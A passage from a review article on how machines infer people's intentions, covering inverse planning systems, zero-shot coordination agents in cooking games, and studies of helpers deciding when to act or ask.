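| A key opens a door of another colour | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Two players work together | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

LIRAS had a clear advantage when keys were reusable. In one scene, the player heads for a blue key that is further away than others. The player is probably after gem B if the key works only once, but gem A is just as likely if the key opens every blue door. Both the participants and LIRAS changed their judgements accordingly. Under the other rules, o3 did about as well as LIRAS without any planner, and newer models have since replaced o3. However, LIRAS used a small, inexpensive language model, and its code shows which rules and goals it considered.

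LIRAS still needs a description of the rules, a list of the available actions and the size of the grid. The language model's code often contains errors, so the system checks it and tries again until it runs. LIRAS can't yet handle continuous movement, and Ying and colleagues say it has difficulty representing interactions between several agents. However, it outputs a full posterior over goals, beliefs or costs, which is what a partner model needs.

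### The newest results

The latest systems need less computation during use or control more carefully what counts as evidence. *MindZero* (2026) trains a language model to infer mental states without labels. The model proposes several explanations for an action and gives each a probability. It earns a higher reward when the explanations it rates more probable make the observed action likely.

Suppose a cook steps towards the tomato. The probability of this move is 0.93 if the cook wants the tomato and 0.07 if the cook wants the lettuce. Leaving out the terms for priors and entropy, the reward is the average of these two probabilities' natural logarithms, weighted by the model's beliefs about what the cook wants. The reward is −0.59 if the model's beliefs are 0.8 for the tomato and 0.2 for the lettuce, and −0.20 if they are 0.95 and 0.05. Training therefore strengthens the model's belief that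 the cook wants the tomato, without needing a label for the cook's goal.

The trained model can then answer in a single pass, without running a planner. But during training, a planner or another language model has to estimate how likely each action is. Any mistaken assumption about how people behave can therefore carry over into the trained model, where it may be harder to notice.

Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, start from a different problem, in which Jessica tells Kevin that a magazine is in the bedroom cabinet, but he looks there and finds nothing. Jessica was trying to help if she thought it was there, but was probably misleading him if she thought it was on the table. Her words are evidence about her intention, but for Kevin they are only a report of where the magazine might be.

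The PIP-ToM system keeps a separate record of what each person saw, did and heard, then adjusts the scores of explanations inside an existing Bayesian method. It multiplies an explanation's score by a factor above 1 for supporting evidence, up to a maximum score of 1, and by a factor below 1 for opposing evidence. It leaves out evidence that the person could not have had. In 50 altered stories where an object sometimes moved while a character was away, the separate records raised the accuracy of inferences about that character's beliefs from 22% to 99%.

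The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MuMA-ToM, the household benchmark mentioned earlier, and on two others. The questions in MMToM-QA are about a person searching for objects, and those in Hi-ToM are about what characters think about each other's thoughts.

| | MuMA-ToM | MMToM-QA | Hi-ToM (part) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 63.6 | 44.0 | 50.0 |
| AutoToM with GPT-4o | 81.4 | 83.0 | 72.5 |
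| PIP-ToM with GPT-4o | 92.6 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 85.4 | 73.8 | 87.0 |
| PIP-ToM with GPT-5.4 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| People | 93.5 | 93.0 | |

Much of AutoToM's advantage over a language model alone has disappeared as language models have improved. On two of the three benchmarks, GPT-5.4 alone now does better than AutoToM with GPT-4o. But added structure still made a large difference in inferring goals. In MMToM-QA, GPT-5.4 alone answered 98% of the questions about beliefs correctly but only 49.7% of those about goals, about the same as guessing. With PIP-ToM, its accuracy on goals rose to 91.3%, slightly above humans' 88.5%.

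With GPT-4o, PIP-ToM used between 7,000 and 23,000 tokens (word fragments the model read or wrote) per question on average, and AutoToM used between 8,000 and 14,000. That is manageable for a single question, but the total would grow quickly for a partner that has to update its beliefs at every step of a game.

Liao and colleagues still had to set the adjustment factors and write rules for interpreting each type of question, and the benchmarks supply the possible answers. PIP-ToM gives each answer a score, and the scores add up to 1, but the researchers warn that they are not necessarily calibrated probabilities, so a score of 0.9 may not mean that the guess is right nine times out of ten. This doesn't matter for choosing the best answer in a test, but it would matter to a cook deciding whether to fetch a plate now or wait for another clue.

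## Can these models be built without human data?

These models can be built without human data in the sense that they don't have to be trained on recordings of people playing. Bayesian Delegation wasn't, and neither were several agents from 2026 that practised only with simulated partners and then did well at cooking tasks with real people. But most of these models still depend on people for the data used to fit a parameter, the description of the task or the tests.

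### Four meanings of "without human data"

A researcher who says a model needs no human data may be making any of four claims. The table gives an example of what would make each one false.

| Claim | What would make it false | True of Bayesian Delegation? |
|---|---|---|
| No training on human behaviour | Learning to cook by copying recorded games | Yes |
| No fitting to human judgements | Choosing β to match what onlookers think a cook is doing | No |
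| No human-designed task structure | Writing the rules of a recipe in advance | No |
| No human text behind a language model | Asking a language model to suggest intentions | Yes |

Recordings of people are slow and expensive to collect for every new kitchen, so a method that avoids them is easier to reuse. Avoiding human judgements matters more when researchers want to treat the model's match with people as evidence for it. A model that depends on a designer's description of the task needs a new description for each task. Human text is a problem mainly because it may already contain good strategies for the game.

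### What Bayesian Delegation takes from people

In both the preprint and the journal article, Wu and colleagues accurately describe the model as "never trained on human data or other agents' behavior". The agent plans from the rules of the kitchen and learns about its partner only during the game.

In the main text of the preprint, Wu and colleagues say that the model captured some of the onlookers' judgements without any training on people. They mention only in an appendix that they chose β = 1.3 to fit those judgements. In the corresponding sentence of the journal version, they describe β as a single free parameter "optimized for correlation with human data". The agents also used this value in the cooking tests, so the onlookers' ratings had some influence on the teamwork.

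The results for Fixed Beliefs, the version that never updates its prior, suggest that this influence was small. Fixed Beliefs is equivalent to Bayesian Delegation with β set to zero, which requires no human ratings. It was only slightly slower than Bayesian Delegation in teams of two, though the gap was wider in teams of three, and it matched the onlookers fairly well. Most of the model's success therefore doesn't depend on the fitted β. A badly chosen β could still do worse than zero, because a very high β makes the model treat one odd step as almost conclusive.

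Wu and colleagues also tested the model against the same onlooker ratings they had used to choose β. Because β is a single parameter fitted to 51 ratings, this probably inflated the correlation only slightly. A cleaner test would choose β on three of the six scenes and predict the ratings for the other three. Better still, researchers could choose the β that lets simulated teams finish soonest before comparing the model with people. The claim about human judgements would then also be true.

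The task structure is a larger human contribution, and it helped the agents a great deal. A search finds the sub-tasks, but people wrote the recipes and rules it searches. When Wu and colleagues tried two standard learning methods, DQN and Q-learning, on whole recipes without the sub-tasks, neither ever succeeded within their computing budget.

Bayesian Delegation uses no language model, but some of its successors do. The spoken version by Groholski and colleagues uses one to interpret messages. The coding agents of Chirra and colleagues improve through self-play alone, but the language models that write them learned from large amounts of human text. That text may include discussions of Overcooked, so it is hard to tell how much of a strategy came from self-play.

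### Practising with an imitation of people

Agents that learn by trial and error need a partner to practise with. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues argued that this partner should behave like a person. They recorded pairs of people playing Overcooked-AI and trained a network to predict which action a person would take in each situation, a method called *behaviour cloning*. They then kept this network fixed and trained another agent to score as many points as possible with it.

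Carroll and colleagues divided the recordings in two and used each part to train a separate model to imitate people. One model was the practice partner, and the other stood in for a human in the tests. Agents that had practised with the first model did significantly better with the second than self-play agents did. In a study with 60 real people, each of whom played with only one type of agent, the pattern was the same but weaker.

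The researchers also tried a planner in place of the learned agent. A model of people helped the planner only when that model exactly matched the partner in the test. Inverse planning may have the same problem, because it also relies on a model of the partner that is never exactly right.

A human proxy is built from human data, and often from very little. In Zhang and colleagues' 2026 division of Carroll and colleagues' public recordings, each kitchen has 12 to 19 games of about 1,200 time steps. Zhang and colleagues kept about 30% of the games for their test proxies, so each proxy imitates the players in only three to five games. An agent that does well with such a proxy may just suit those few players. If researchers choose between versions of an agent by how well each scores with a proxy, human data has influenced the agent even though it never trained on any.

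### Practising with many simulated partners

Two years later, Strouse and colleagues used many different simulated partners instead of models that imitate people. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, first trains 32 agents separately through self-play. It saves a frozen copy of each agent before training, when the agent reaches half its final score, and at the end of training. A new agent then trains with all 96 frozen copies.

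The 32 training runs produce different conventions, such as walking round the central counter clockwise or anticlockwise. The earlier versions add different levels of skill. A half-trained cook wanders and puts onions in odd places, as a beginner might, so the agent learns to get soup delivered without perfect help. When Strouse and colleagues left these versions out, the agent did worse with new partners.

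In the main test, 114 people played with the Fictitious Co-Play agent and several others, including one trained with an imitation of people, the method Carroll and colleagues had used. People earned more points with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with the others and preferred playing with it. This is good evidence that an agent can learn to work with people without practising on human behaviour. A more accurate imitation might have made a better practice partner, though, so the result does not show that human data is useless. Strouse and colleagues also used a human proxy in some tests, so "without human data" in their title applies only to training.

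Researchers have since looked for better kinds of variety. Four studies from 2026 took different approaches, all without training on recordings of people.

### Choosing a strategy for each partner

An agent that practises with many partners may settle on a strategy that works only moderately well with each of them. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) instead trained several specialists, and their agent chooses between them during the game.

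The method starts with ten pairs of simulated agents. Each agent gets its own random bonuses or penalties for events such as picking up a plate, which leads the pairs to develop different habits. The researchers then swap partners between pairs and measure how similar two pairs are:

similarity = total points of the two mixed pairs / total points of the two original pairs

Suppose the original pairs earn 100 and 140 points, and the mixed pairs earn 50 and 70. The similarity is 120/240, or 0.5. An algorithm groups the pairs that work well together, and the researchers train one specialist for each group. In one kitchen, the ten pairs formed three groups.

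To recognise which group a new partner resembles, the agent uses networks that predict what the partner will do next with an object, such as putting an onion in a particular pot. The researchers defined 44 of these intentions in advance. Each group has its own predictor, and a general predictor is trained on all the groups. At each step, the agent uses the specialist for the group whose predictor has differed least from the general one so far in the game.

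For example, suppose the general predictor assigns "put an onion in the left pot" a probability of 0.8. On the researchers' measure, a group predictor that assigns it 0.7 differs by 0.03, and one that assigns it 0.2 differs by 0.83. This method identifies a partner indirectly, by comparing one prediction with another. A more direct method would use Bayes' rule to find which group's predictor had made the partner's actual actions most likely.

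The agent did at least as well as a single all-purpose agent in six of seven kitchens, and in all seven when players could see only part of the kitchen. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, its advantage generally grew as the number of practice partners increased from 5 to 75.

Ni and colleagues tested their agent only with simulated partners that came from the same training method as its practice partners, not with people or human proxies. The intention labels also assume that a partner never changes their mind on the way to an object and never presses the wrong button, which is safer to assume about a trained program than about a person.

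### Partners that avoid part of the game

In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied how practice partners behave by penalizing them for coming close to certain states. In one kitchen, for example, a partner might lose points for coming close to a state in which it stands in a certain passage, so it has to find another way to make soup. Each blocked state can produce a different habit, and the main agent has to cope with all of these habits without knowing which state is blocked. The main agent spends the rest of its training with copies of itself.

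Blocking the wrong state could stop a partner from picking up a plate and so from delivering soup, which would leave little to learn from working with it. The method therefore estimates how much each block would reduce the partner's expected reward, and gradually makes the more damaging blocks rarer. By the end of training, a block's probability is proportional to exp(−loss), where loss is the estimated reduction, so a block whose loss is 3 higher than another's comes up about a twentieth as often.

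A simple game shows why variety is needed. Four agents start in the middle of a grid and must each reach a different goal. There are 24 ways to divide the goals among them. Ordinary self-play agents averaged 990 points with their own copies but only 77 with agents from other training runs. Agents trained with state blocking averaged 982 and 957, respectively.

The results in Overcooked point the same way. The table gives average cross-play scores.

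| | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 32 | 41 | 187 | 10 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 107 | 166 | 227 | 140 |
| State blocking | 168 | 316 | 256 | 160 |

Some of this improvement may have little to do with understanding a partner. Gessler and colleagues had found that self-play agents also improve greatly in Counter Circuit when their training games start from a wider range of situations. A partner that takes unusual routes similarly leads the agent into situations it would otherwise never see.

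Kang and colleagues tested their agent with human proxies and real people. Each of 40 participants played 35 one-minute games, one for every combination of seven methods and five kitchens. State blocking had the highest average score in all five kitchens, with both people and proxies. It also had the fewest collisions per delivery and the highest ratings for coordination. But the researchers tuned two of its settings separately for each kitchen, so a new kitchen might need more tuning.

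### Partners who are out of sight

In a large kitchen, a cook who can see only nearby squares will often lose track of the other cook. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, gave their agent explicit beliefs to use when this happens. A location belief assigns probabilities to the partner's current position and their positions up to 20 steps later. A behavioural belief predicts which actions the partner will take over the next nine steps and which they tend to take after that.

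The agent updates both beliefs from what it has seen so far. During training, the simulator supplies the partner's true positions and actions as labels, but afterwards the agent has only its own limited view. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these labels may be hard to get outside a simulator.

A second network learns from the games of 24 simulated agents, then generates new practice partners with related habits. A limited view makes this harder because partners with different habits can look the same when they are out of sight for much of the game. So the researchers first trained a version that receives what both players see, then used it to teach a version that receives only one player's view.

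The main tests used a burrito-making game and 12 unfamiliar simulated partners. In the most open kitchen, the agent earned 249 points on average, compared with 166 for the best rival. Its score fell to 213 without the behavioural belief, 211 without the location belief, and 182 without either. In a kitchen where the cooks had to stay in separate areas, the agent had no clear advantage, scoring 25.4 points to the best rival's 24.0.

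Yang and colleagues also tested the agent with 66 people, who each played with it and two rival agents. People earned the most points with the new agent, ranked it first most often and gave it the highest average rating in all six survey categories. The study did not use human proxies.

### New partners in new kitchens

Most of these agents train and play in the same kitchen. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang and colleagues varied both the partners and the kitchens. They first trained agents by self-play in many computer-generated kitchens. The final agent then practised in such kitchens with six of these agents, each saved at an early, middle and late stage of training.

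The practice partners had developed different conventions even though they had all seen many kitchens. In one corner of Coordination Ring, for example, some agents carrying an onion preferred to go clockwise and others anticlockwise. Such differences also matter in a simpler foraging game. With new partners and a new layout, an agent that had practised in many layouts but only with itself earned about half as much as the agent that had also practised with varied partners.

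Zhang and colleagues tested their agent with human proxies in five kitchens and with 73 people in two. It had not trained in any of these kitchens, while most of the other agents had trained separately in each one. It still earned the most points on average with both proxies and people. The participants rated it more adaptable and less frustrating than the other agents, and less likely to get in their way.

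| | Published in 2026 | Tested with people | Tested with human proxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ni and colleagues | February | No | No |
| Kang and colleagues | May | 40 | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues | October | 66 | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | November | 73 | Yes |

Nobody has tested these four agents against one another, so it isn't clear which kind of variety works best. The agents still depend on task structure designed by people. Kang and colleagues gave their agents 3 extra points during training for putting an ingredient in a pot and 5 for picking up a finished soup. Yang and colleagues used similar bonuses, which they gradually removed, and Ni and colleagues wrote the 44 intention labels.

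Learning also takes a lot of practice. Zhang and colleagues trained each agent for 3 billion time steps, compared with 30 million for state blocking. Bayesian Delegation needs no practice, but its planner may take many seconds to choose each move during the game.

### Inferring intentions or only reacting well

An agent can be a good partner without inferring anyone's intentions. For example, it can learn to step aside whenever a cook approaches with a full plate, because that is usually a good move. Researchers need a way to check whether a learned agent is inferring intentions, since it usually outputs only its own next action, whereas Bayesian Delegation outputs a probability for each sub-task its partner might be doing.

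Zhang and colleagues' agent makes this easier because it also learns to predict the next state of the game. It receives its own planned action but not its partner's, so it has to anticipate what the partner will do to predict accurately. The researchers compared the partner's current position with the predicted one to see whether the agent expected the partner to move up, down, left or right, or to stay put. The agent predicted the moves of both simulated and human partners better than chance. It was also more accurate in games where people earned more points, perhaps because skilled players are easier to predict.

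Beating chance on this test doesn't require much insight. Guessing at random among five movements will be right 20% of the time. If people stay put on 40% of steps, always predicting "stay" will be right twice as often. The test also leaves out the most informative actions. Putting an onion in a pot doesn't change a cook's position, so it looks the same as standing still. One step also often fits several intentions, so an agent could predict it without knowing which one the cook has.

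There is better evidence that the agent recognises how skilled its partner is. A simple classifier could predict from the agent's internal state whether a simulated partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training, and its accuracy improved as the game went on. When the agent played with people, the classifier's estimates loosely matched their self-reported experience with Overcooked.

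The agent also acts differently with partners of different skill. In one situation, a distant pot needs one more onion and a nearby pot needs two. With a skilled partner, the agent tends to put its onion in the nearby pot, presumably because it can rely on the partner to add the last one. With a poorly trained partner, it tends to walk to the distant pot and finish that soup itself. This adaptation is useful, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that the agent captures "broad skill level rather than fine-grained, partner-specific action intent".

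The other studies leave similar doubts. Kang and colleagues' agent uses a prediction of its partner's next action, but the predictor receives only the current state of the game, so it makes the same prediction for any two partners in the same situation, whatever they did earlier. Most of the benefit came from varied practice. Removing the predictor lowered the cross-play score in Counter Circuit from 168 to 142, while removing the partners with blocked states lowered it to 38.

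Ni and colleagues' agent predicts intentions but may not need to. When they replaced the 44 intentions with the game's six basic actions, it did only slightly worse. The predictions seem to help mainly by showing which group a partner belongs to, and basic actions show that almost as well.

Yang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a learned agent uses beliefs about its partner. When they blocked these beliefs from reaching the part of the network that chooses actions, the agent's choices changed most after its partner went out of sight. Its scores fell most with the partners it saw least. But these beliefs concern positions and actions, so the agent may know that its partner is probably near the stove without knowing what they are cooking.

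Learning to predict a partner does not always help, either. When Yang and colleagues trained one of the rival agents to also predict its partner's location and current action, its average score fell from 163 to 89. The new task may have interfered with learning to cook, since both relied on the same part of the network.

A more direct test would use two partners with the same skill and habits but different aims. After earlier actions that reveal their aims, both could walk along the same path, one to fetch a tomato and the other a plate. If the agent prepares for the correct item before the partners' paths separate, it has inferred more than a partner's skill or next step.

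## Do machines that infer intentions cooperate better with people?

Inferring a person's intentions sometimes makes a machine a better partner, but few studies have tested this with people, and their results differ. A Minecraft helper that inferred what players were building saved them work. A robot that inferred its partner's goal finished a little sooner than one that didn't, but only five people tried it. In another study, 100 people showed no clear preference for language models with improved theory of mind. To be a good partner, a machine also has to decide whether its guess is good enough to act on.

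### From a belief to an action

Suppose a robot estimates a 0.7 probability that its partner wants soup and a 0.3 probability that they want salad. Helping with the soup gains 10 if the robot is right and loses 20 if it is wrong, because someone has to undo the work. Asking first loses 2 for the interruption, but the robot then helps with the right dish.

| Option | Calculation | Expected value |
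|---|---|---|
| Help with the soup now | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 | 1 |
| Wait | | 0 |
| Ask, then help | 10 − 2 | 8 |

The robot should ask. If p is the probability of soup, helping at once has an expected value of 30p − 20, which is better than waiting when p is above 0.67 and better than asking only when p is above about 0.93. A robot that always acted on the most probable intention, as Bayesian Delegation does when choosing its sub-task, would start the soup even at p = 0.55, with an expected loss of 3.5.

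The thresholds depend on how much is lost by guessing wrong or by asking. If a wrong guess lost only 2 and a question lost 5, then at a 0.7 probability of guessing right, helping at once would be worth 6.4 and asking would be worth 5. So a robot can hand someone a spoon based on a guess, but should ask before pouring tomato into their blender.

This way of deciding is older than any of the cooking models. In 1999, Eric Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described a program called LookOut that read a user's email and offered to open the calendar or arrange a meeting. The program acts only if the probability that the user wants the service is above a threshold:

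p* = L / (L + G)

G is how much better acting is than waiting when the user wants the service, and L is how much worse it is when they don't. For the soup, G is 10 and L is 20, so p* is 0.67.

LookOut used the words of each message to estimate the probability that the user wanted to schedule an appointment. It did nothing if the probability was low, asked the user if it was higher, and filled in an appointment for the user to check if it was higher still. When the day was unclear, it did less, displaying the most relevant week and leaving the user to choose. A kitchen robot that was unsure what a person wanted could similarly put a knife within reach without starting to chop.

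### Combining words with actions

A person can also make their intention clearer by saying something. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, added instructions to inverse planning. Leaving out some detail, the calculation is

P(g | u, a) ∝ P(g) × P(u | g) × ∏ P(aₜ | g)

where g is the goal, u is what the person said and the a's are the actions. The only new term is P(u | g), the probability that someone with that goal would have said those words.

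The model first works out the best joint plan for each goal. It then picks out the steps worth mentioning, such as handing over a key, and leaves out ordinary movement. Finally, a language model estimates how likely a person would be to express those steps in the words they used.

Suppose a cook walks towards a shelf that holds both tomatoes and plates, so "chop the tomato" and "fetch a plate" are equally likely goals, with probability 0.5 each. The cook then says, "Can you bring me the knife?" If the probability of saying this is 0.3 for someone who wants to chop and 0.01 for someone who wants a plate, the probability that the cook wants to chop rises to 0.97. The request is informative even though it doesn't mention a tomato, because only the chopping plan involves a knife.

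Ying and colleagues tested the model on a two-player version of the game with keys and gems. A human player wants one of four gems, and a robot can fetch keys and open doors. In one scene, the human can walk straight to the green gem. The red gem is near a red door, and the yellow and blue gems are near a blue door. When the human asks the robot to unlock the blue door, both people and the model judge the yellow and blue gems more likely to be the goal. Someone who wanted the green gem wouldn't need help, and someone who wanted the red gem would ask for the red door.

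The 120 participants watched scenes like this and ticked every gem they thought the pair might be trying to get. Half of them saw the instruction and half saw only the movements. The correlation between the model's beliefs and people's was 0.965 with instructions and 0.925 without. It fell to 0.87 when people saw the instructions but the model did not use them. The researchers chose the model's level of randomness to match people, although many other values gave similar correlations.

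Unlike the studies of onlookers described earlier, this one also scored accuracy. The table gives the average probability assigned to the true goal.

| | Before any movement | Midway | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with the instruction | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Model, with the instruction | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| People, movements only | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Model, movements only | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.98 |

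The instruction helped most at the start, when a good guess is most useful to a partner. By the end, the players' movements had made the goal clear anyway. The model was slightly more accurate than people, perhaps partly because the researchers generated the movements with an automated planner and some hand editing, so the players' behavior closely matched the model's assumptions. The model could also go wrong when a person stood idle for a few steps.

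### Following an ambiguous request

CLIPS, the successor to the 2023 model, uses the same kind of inference to help people rather than only observe them. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) designed it for requests that are unclear on their own, as described in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*. For example, if someone in a simulated home puts three plates on the table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?", a helpful partner brings three of each.

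CLIPS chooses the action with the lowest expected cost:

expected cost of an action = Σ P(g) × (cost of reaching g after that action)

This can lead to a different choice from acting on the most probable goal. Suppose a robot thinks its partner is making salad with probability 0.6 and soup with probability 0.4. It can fetch either the salad bowl or a knife, which both dishes need. The table shows how many more steps the meal would take after each choice.

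| Robot fetches | If salad | If soup | Expected steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The salad bowl | 4 | 12 | 7.2 |
| A knife | 5 | 6 | 5.4 |

CLIPS would fetch the knife, which is nearly as useful as the bowl for salad and much more useful for soup, whereas a robot that treated salad as certain would fetch the bowl. In one test problem, a person asks the robot to unlock a red door when there are two. CLIPS unlocks the one that leads to both of the gems the person might want.

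Bayesian Delegation also differs from CLIPS in that it counts an agent's own actions as evidence about the team's plan, as an outside observer would. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that this can mislead a helper. Suppose the person wants either the green gem, which they can reach alone, or the blue one, which is behind a locked door. Under the best joint plan, the robot would stand still with a probability of 0.9 per step if the goal were green and 0.1 if it were blue. After two steps of doing nothing, a robot that started with equal beliefs would give green a probability of 0.99 and conclude from its own inaction that the person doesn't need help.

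CLIPS avoids this by updating its beliefs only on what the person does and says. Bayesian Delegation agents all run the same calculation, but a robot and the person it helps don't, so the robot has less reason to treat its own hesitation as evidence.

The researchers tested CLIPS on 30 problems with keys and gems. They also asked 100 people to judge the goal of the person in each problem and choose how the robot should help, with 50 people rating each problem. The last two columns of the table are relative to CLIPS, so 1.26 means 26% more than CLIPS.

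| | Probability of the true goal | Share of chosen help that was right | Length of the plan | Cost to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Instructions only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1.26 | 1.18 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 1.68 | 1.46 |
| Most efficient literal reading | | 0.65 | 1.55 | 1.58 |
| Human raters | 0.67 | 0.83 | | |

Helpers that took requests literally did badly because people leave out details when they ask for help. In one problem, the person asks for a single red key but needs two to reach the gem. CLIPS fetches both, while a literal helper fetches only one. CLIPS also produced the shortest plans in 25 household problems.

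These results support combining words with actions, but CLIPS helped a simulated player rather than a real person. The player followed a joint plan towards the goal, which is what CLIPS assumes people do. CLIPS also stopped updating its beliefs before it started to help, so the test didn't show whether it could recover from a wrong guess.

CLIPS can't ask questions either. Its rule picks each action as if the robot will know the true goal right afterwards, so a question never looks worth asking. In the soup example, it would compare only helping and waiting, and miss asking, which is worth 8. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose fixing this by planning over the robot's future beliefs as well as future states, which takes more computation.

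### Learning when to ask

An assistant can also learn from practice when a question is worth asking. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to help with maths, code and writing. In each round, the model can ask a question, work on a draft or submit its latest draft as final. When it drafts, it predicts how the user will reply and revises until it predicts that the user will be satisfied or it reaches a limit. The user sees only the last version.

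Training rewards the model for a good result and deducts up to one point of task score out of 100 for the length of the conversation. A separate part of the training teaches the model to predict the user's replies, using the actual reply to each draft as the correct answer.

The model solved 79.6% of the maths problems, compared with 74.1% for a version trained by ordinary trial and error. It also did better at code and writing. Removing only the training in predicting replies lowered scores in all three areas. That training also reduced the number of replies users needed to send by 8% on the coding tasks and 17% on the writing tasks.

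The trained model never asked questions about maths problems, which are fully stated, but questions made up about a third of its choices in writing tasks, where the user knows much more than the request includes. When Zeng and colleagues altered the training so that the model kept asking questions in all three areas, its scores fell in all three. This fits the soup calculation, in which a question is worth asking only when the answer could change what the helper does.

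Another language model simulated all the users in these experiments. A simulated user always answers and can't be annoyed. It may also be easier to predict than a person, so the researchers say the most important next step is a study with people.

### Helping people build

The strongest live evidence comes from a block-building game. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a helper for a simplified version of Minecraft. The helper doesn't know what house the player wants. This is an *assistance game*, in which the two players share a reward that only the human knows.

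Listing the possible goals, as CLIPS does, is impractical here because the building area has 1,100 positions and ten types of block (counting air), and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. The helper instead uses a neural network to predict which block belongs in each position and what the player will do next. It then uses these predictions to simulate possible futures and picks the most promising action.

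A standard learning method that had to learn to predict and act at the same time barely helped. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. The table shows the results with a simulated player trained to imitate people.

| | House completed | Player's actions | House built by the helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player alone | 70.8% | 200 | |
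| Best version of the standard method | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The helper's actions suit its uncertainty about the house the player wants. Once the player has marked the outline, it digs out the foundation, a task that requires little knowledge of the finished house. If it builds a wall too high and the player breaks one block, it treats this correction as evidence about the whole wall and removes the other extra blocks.

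With real players, the helper significantly reduced the number of actions people needed. Players rated it much more helpful than an assistant trained to imitate human builders, and nearly as helpful as an expert human. This is good evidence that a machine can help people while their goal is still uncertain. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of inferring the goal, though, because the imitating assistant also couldn't plan ahead. Similarly, some of the zero-shot cooking agents that did well with people may have just reacted well, without inferring intentions.

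### Five people and a robot arm

A pilot study from August 2026 isolates the effect better, but is very small. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) had a person and a robot arm take turns placing nine coloured pieces. Each had a picture, hidden from the other, of how the finished structure should look from their own side. The structure had to match both pictures.

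Five graduate students each worked with three versions of the robot in random order. The first version used a language model to plan, talk and infer the person's target picture. The second was identical except that it didn't infer the target. The third used a policy trained through self-play.

| | Planning with inference | Planning without inference | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps | 5.2 | 6.4 | 10.2 |
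| Participants who finished | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Average trust score afterwards | 84.9 | 81.1 | 57.1 |

Before the experiment, the average trust score was 68.6. Four people gave up on the self-play robot in frustration, so its average step count comes mostly from unfinished games.

The robot considered four pictures as possible targets, one of which the researchers never gave to anyone. For each picture, a language model predicted what the person would do if they had it, and compared this with what they had actually done. The probability the robot assigned to the true picture averaged 0.25 at first and rose after each of the robot's two updates.

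The first two columns give the fair comparison because they differ only in inference. The inferring robot did better by 1.2 steps and 3.8 points of trust, but with five people, differences of that size could easily be due to chance. The robot also updated its beliefs only once every two steps, so in a game of about five steps it had little time to use what it had learned. Inference would be more likely to help in a longer task.

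The self-play robot did far worse, and four out of five people abandoned it, but it was also at a disadvantage because its policy did not use what people said. The simulations alone would have favored this robot. Two self-play policies working together finished all ten of their games, in five steps on average, while pairs of language-model planners finished only six in ten and needed about 12 steps. Mixed pairs never finished within the limit of 15 steps.

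### Better theory of mind in conversation

Most people meet language models in conversation, not across a table of blocks. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, tested whether improving a model's theory of mind makes it more useful there. They used four techniques that raise scores on the usual story-based tests:

- prompting the model to imagine what might happen next and reflect on it
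- prompting it to take the other person's perspective
- training it on worked examples
- training it by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers

They applied these methods to GPT-4o and a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, but couldn't use reinforcement learning on GPT-4o. The tests covered nine kinds of task with simulated users.

No technique produced a statistically significant improvement on maths, physics, moral questions, coding or editing. The best overall gain on the question-answering tasks was a quarter of a percentage point. Training on examples significantly lowered Llama's physics score, from 74.8% to 68.2%.

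The results were better for counselling and emotional support. Prompting GPT-4o to look ahead and reflect raised its average score from 7.37 to 7.58 on one set of conversations and from 7.36 to 7.54 on the other. But both kinds of training significantly lowered Llama's scores for ethical conduct, with the largest drop, from 5.92 to 5.52, after reinforcement learning.

Then 100 people each chose a personal topic, such as academic pressure or a crisis at work, and talked about it for three rounds. In each round, they ranked anonymous replies from the original model and the altered versions from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). For GPT-4o, the average rank was 2.43 for the best technique and 2.53 for the original model. The differences were not significant for either model (p = 0.52 and 0.94), and people hardly agreed on the order.

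Gong and colleagues offer two plausible explanations: the improvements are too small for people to notice, or different people want different things from the conversation. The study doesn't rule out a small preference, because each model family had only about half of the participants. It also provides little evidence about inverse planning, since none of the four techniques uses it and people did not take part in the goal-directed tasks. It does show that a higher score on stories about other people's beliefs is weak evidence that a model will be a better partner.

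### Task score, effort and opinion

"Better cooperation" can mean that the pair achieves more, that the person does less, or that the person prefers the experience. The Minecraft helper reduced the person's effort and improved their opinion of the experience, but a helper can do one without the other.

Effort can mean the time a task takes or the mental work it requires. A study that measures only one can miss how assistance affects the other. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), AI assistance significantly reduced mental effort on 17 of 24 tasks but made people slower on five. One of the five was naming the colour that results from mixing white and black. Someone who already knows the answer loses time by consulting an assistant.

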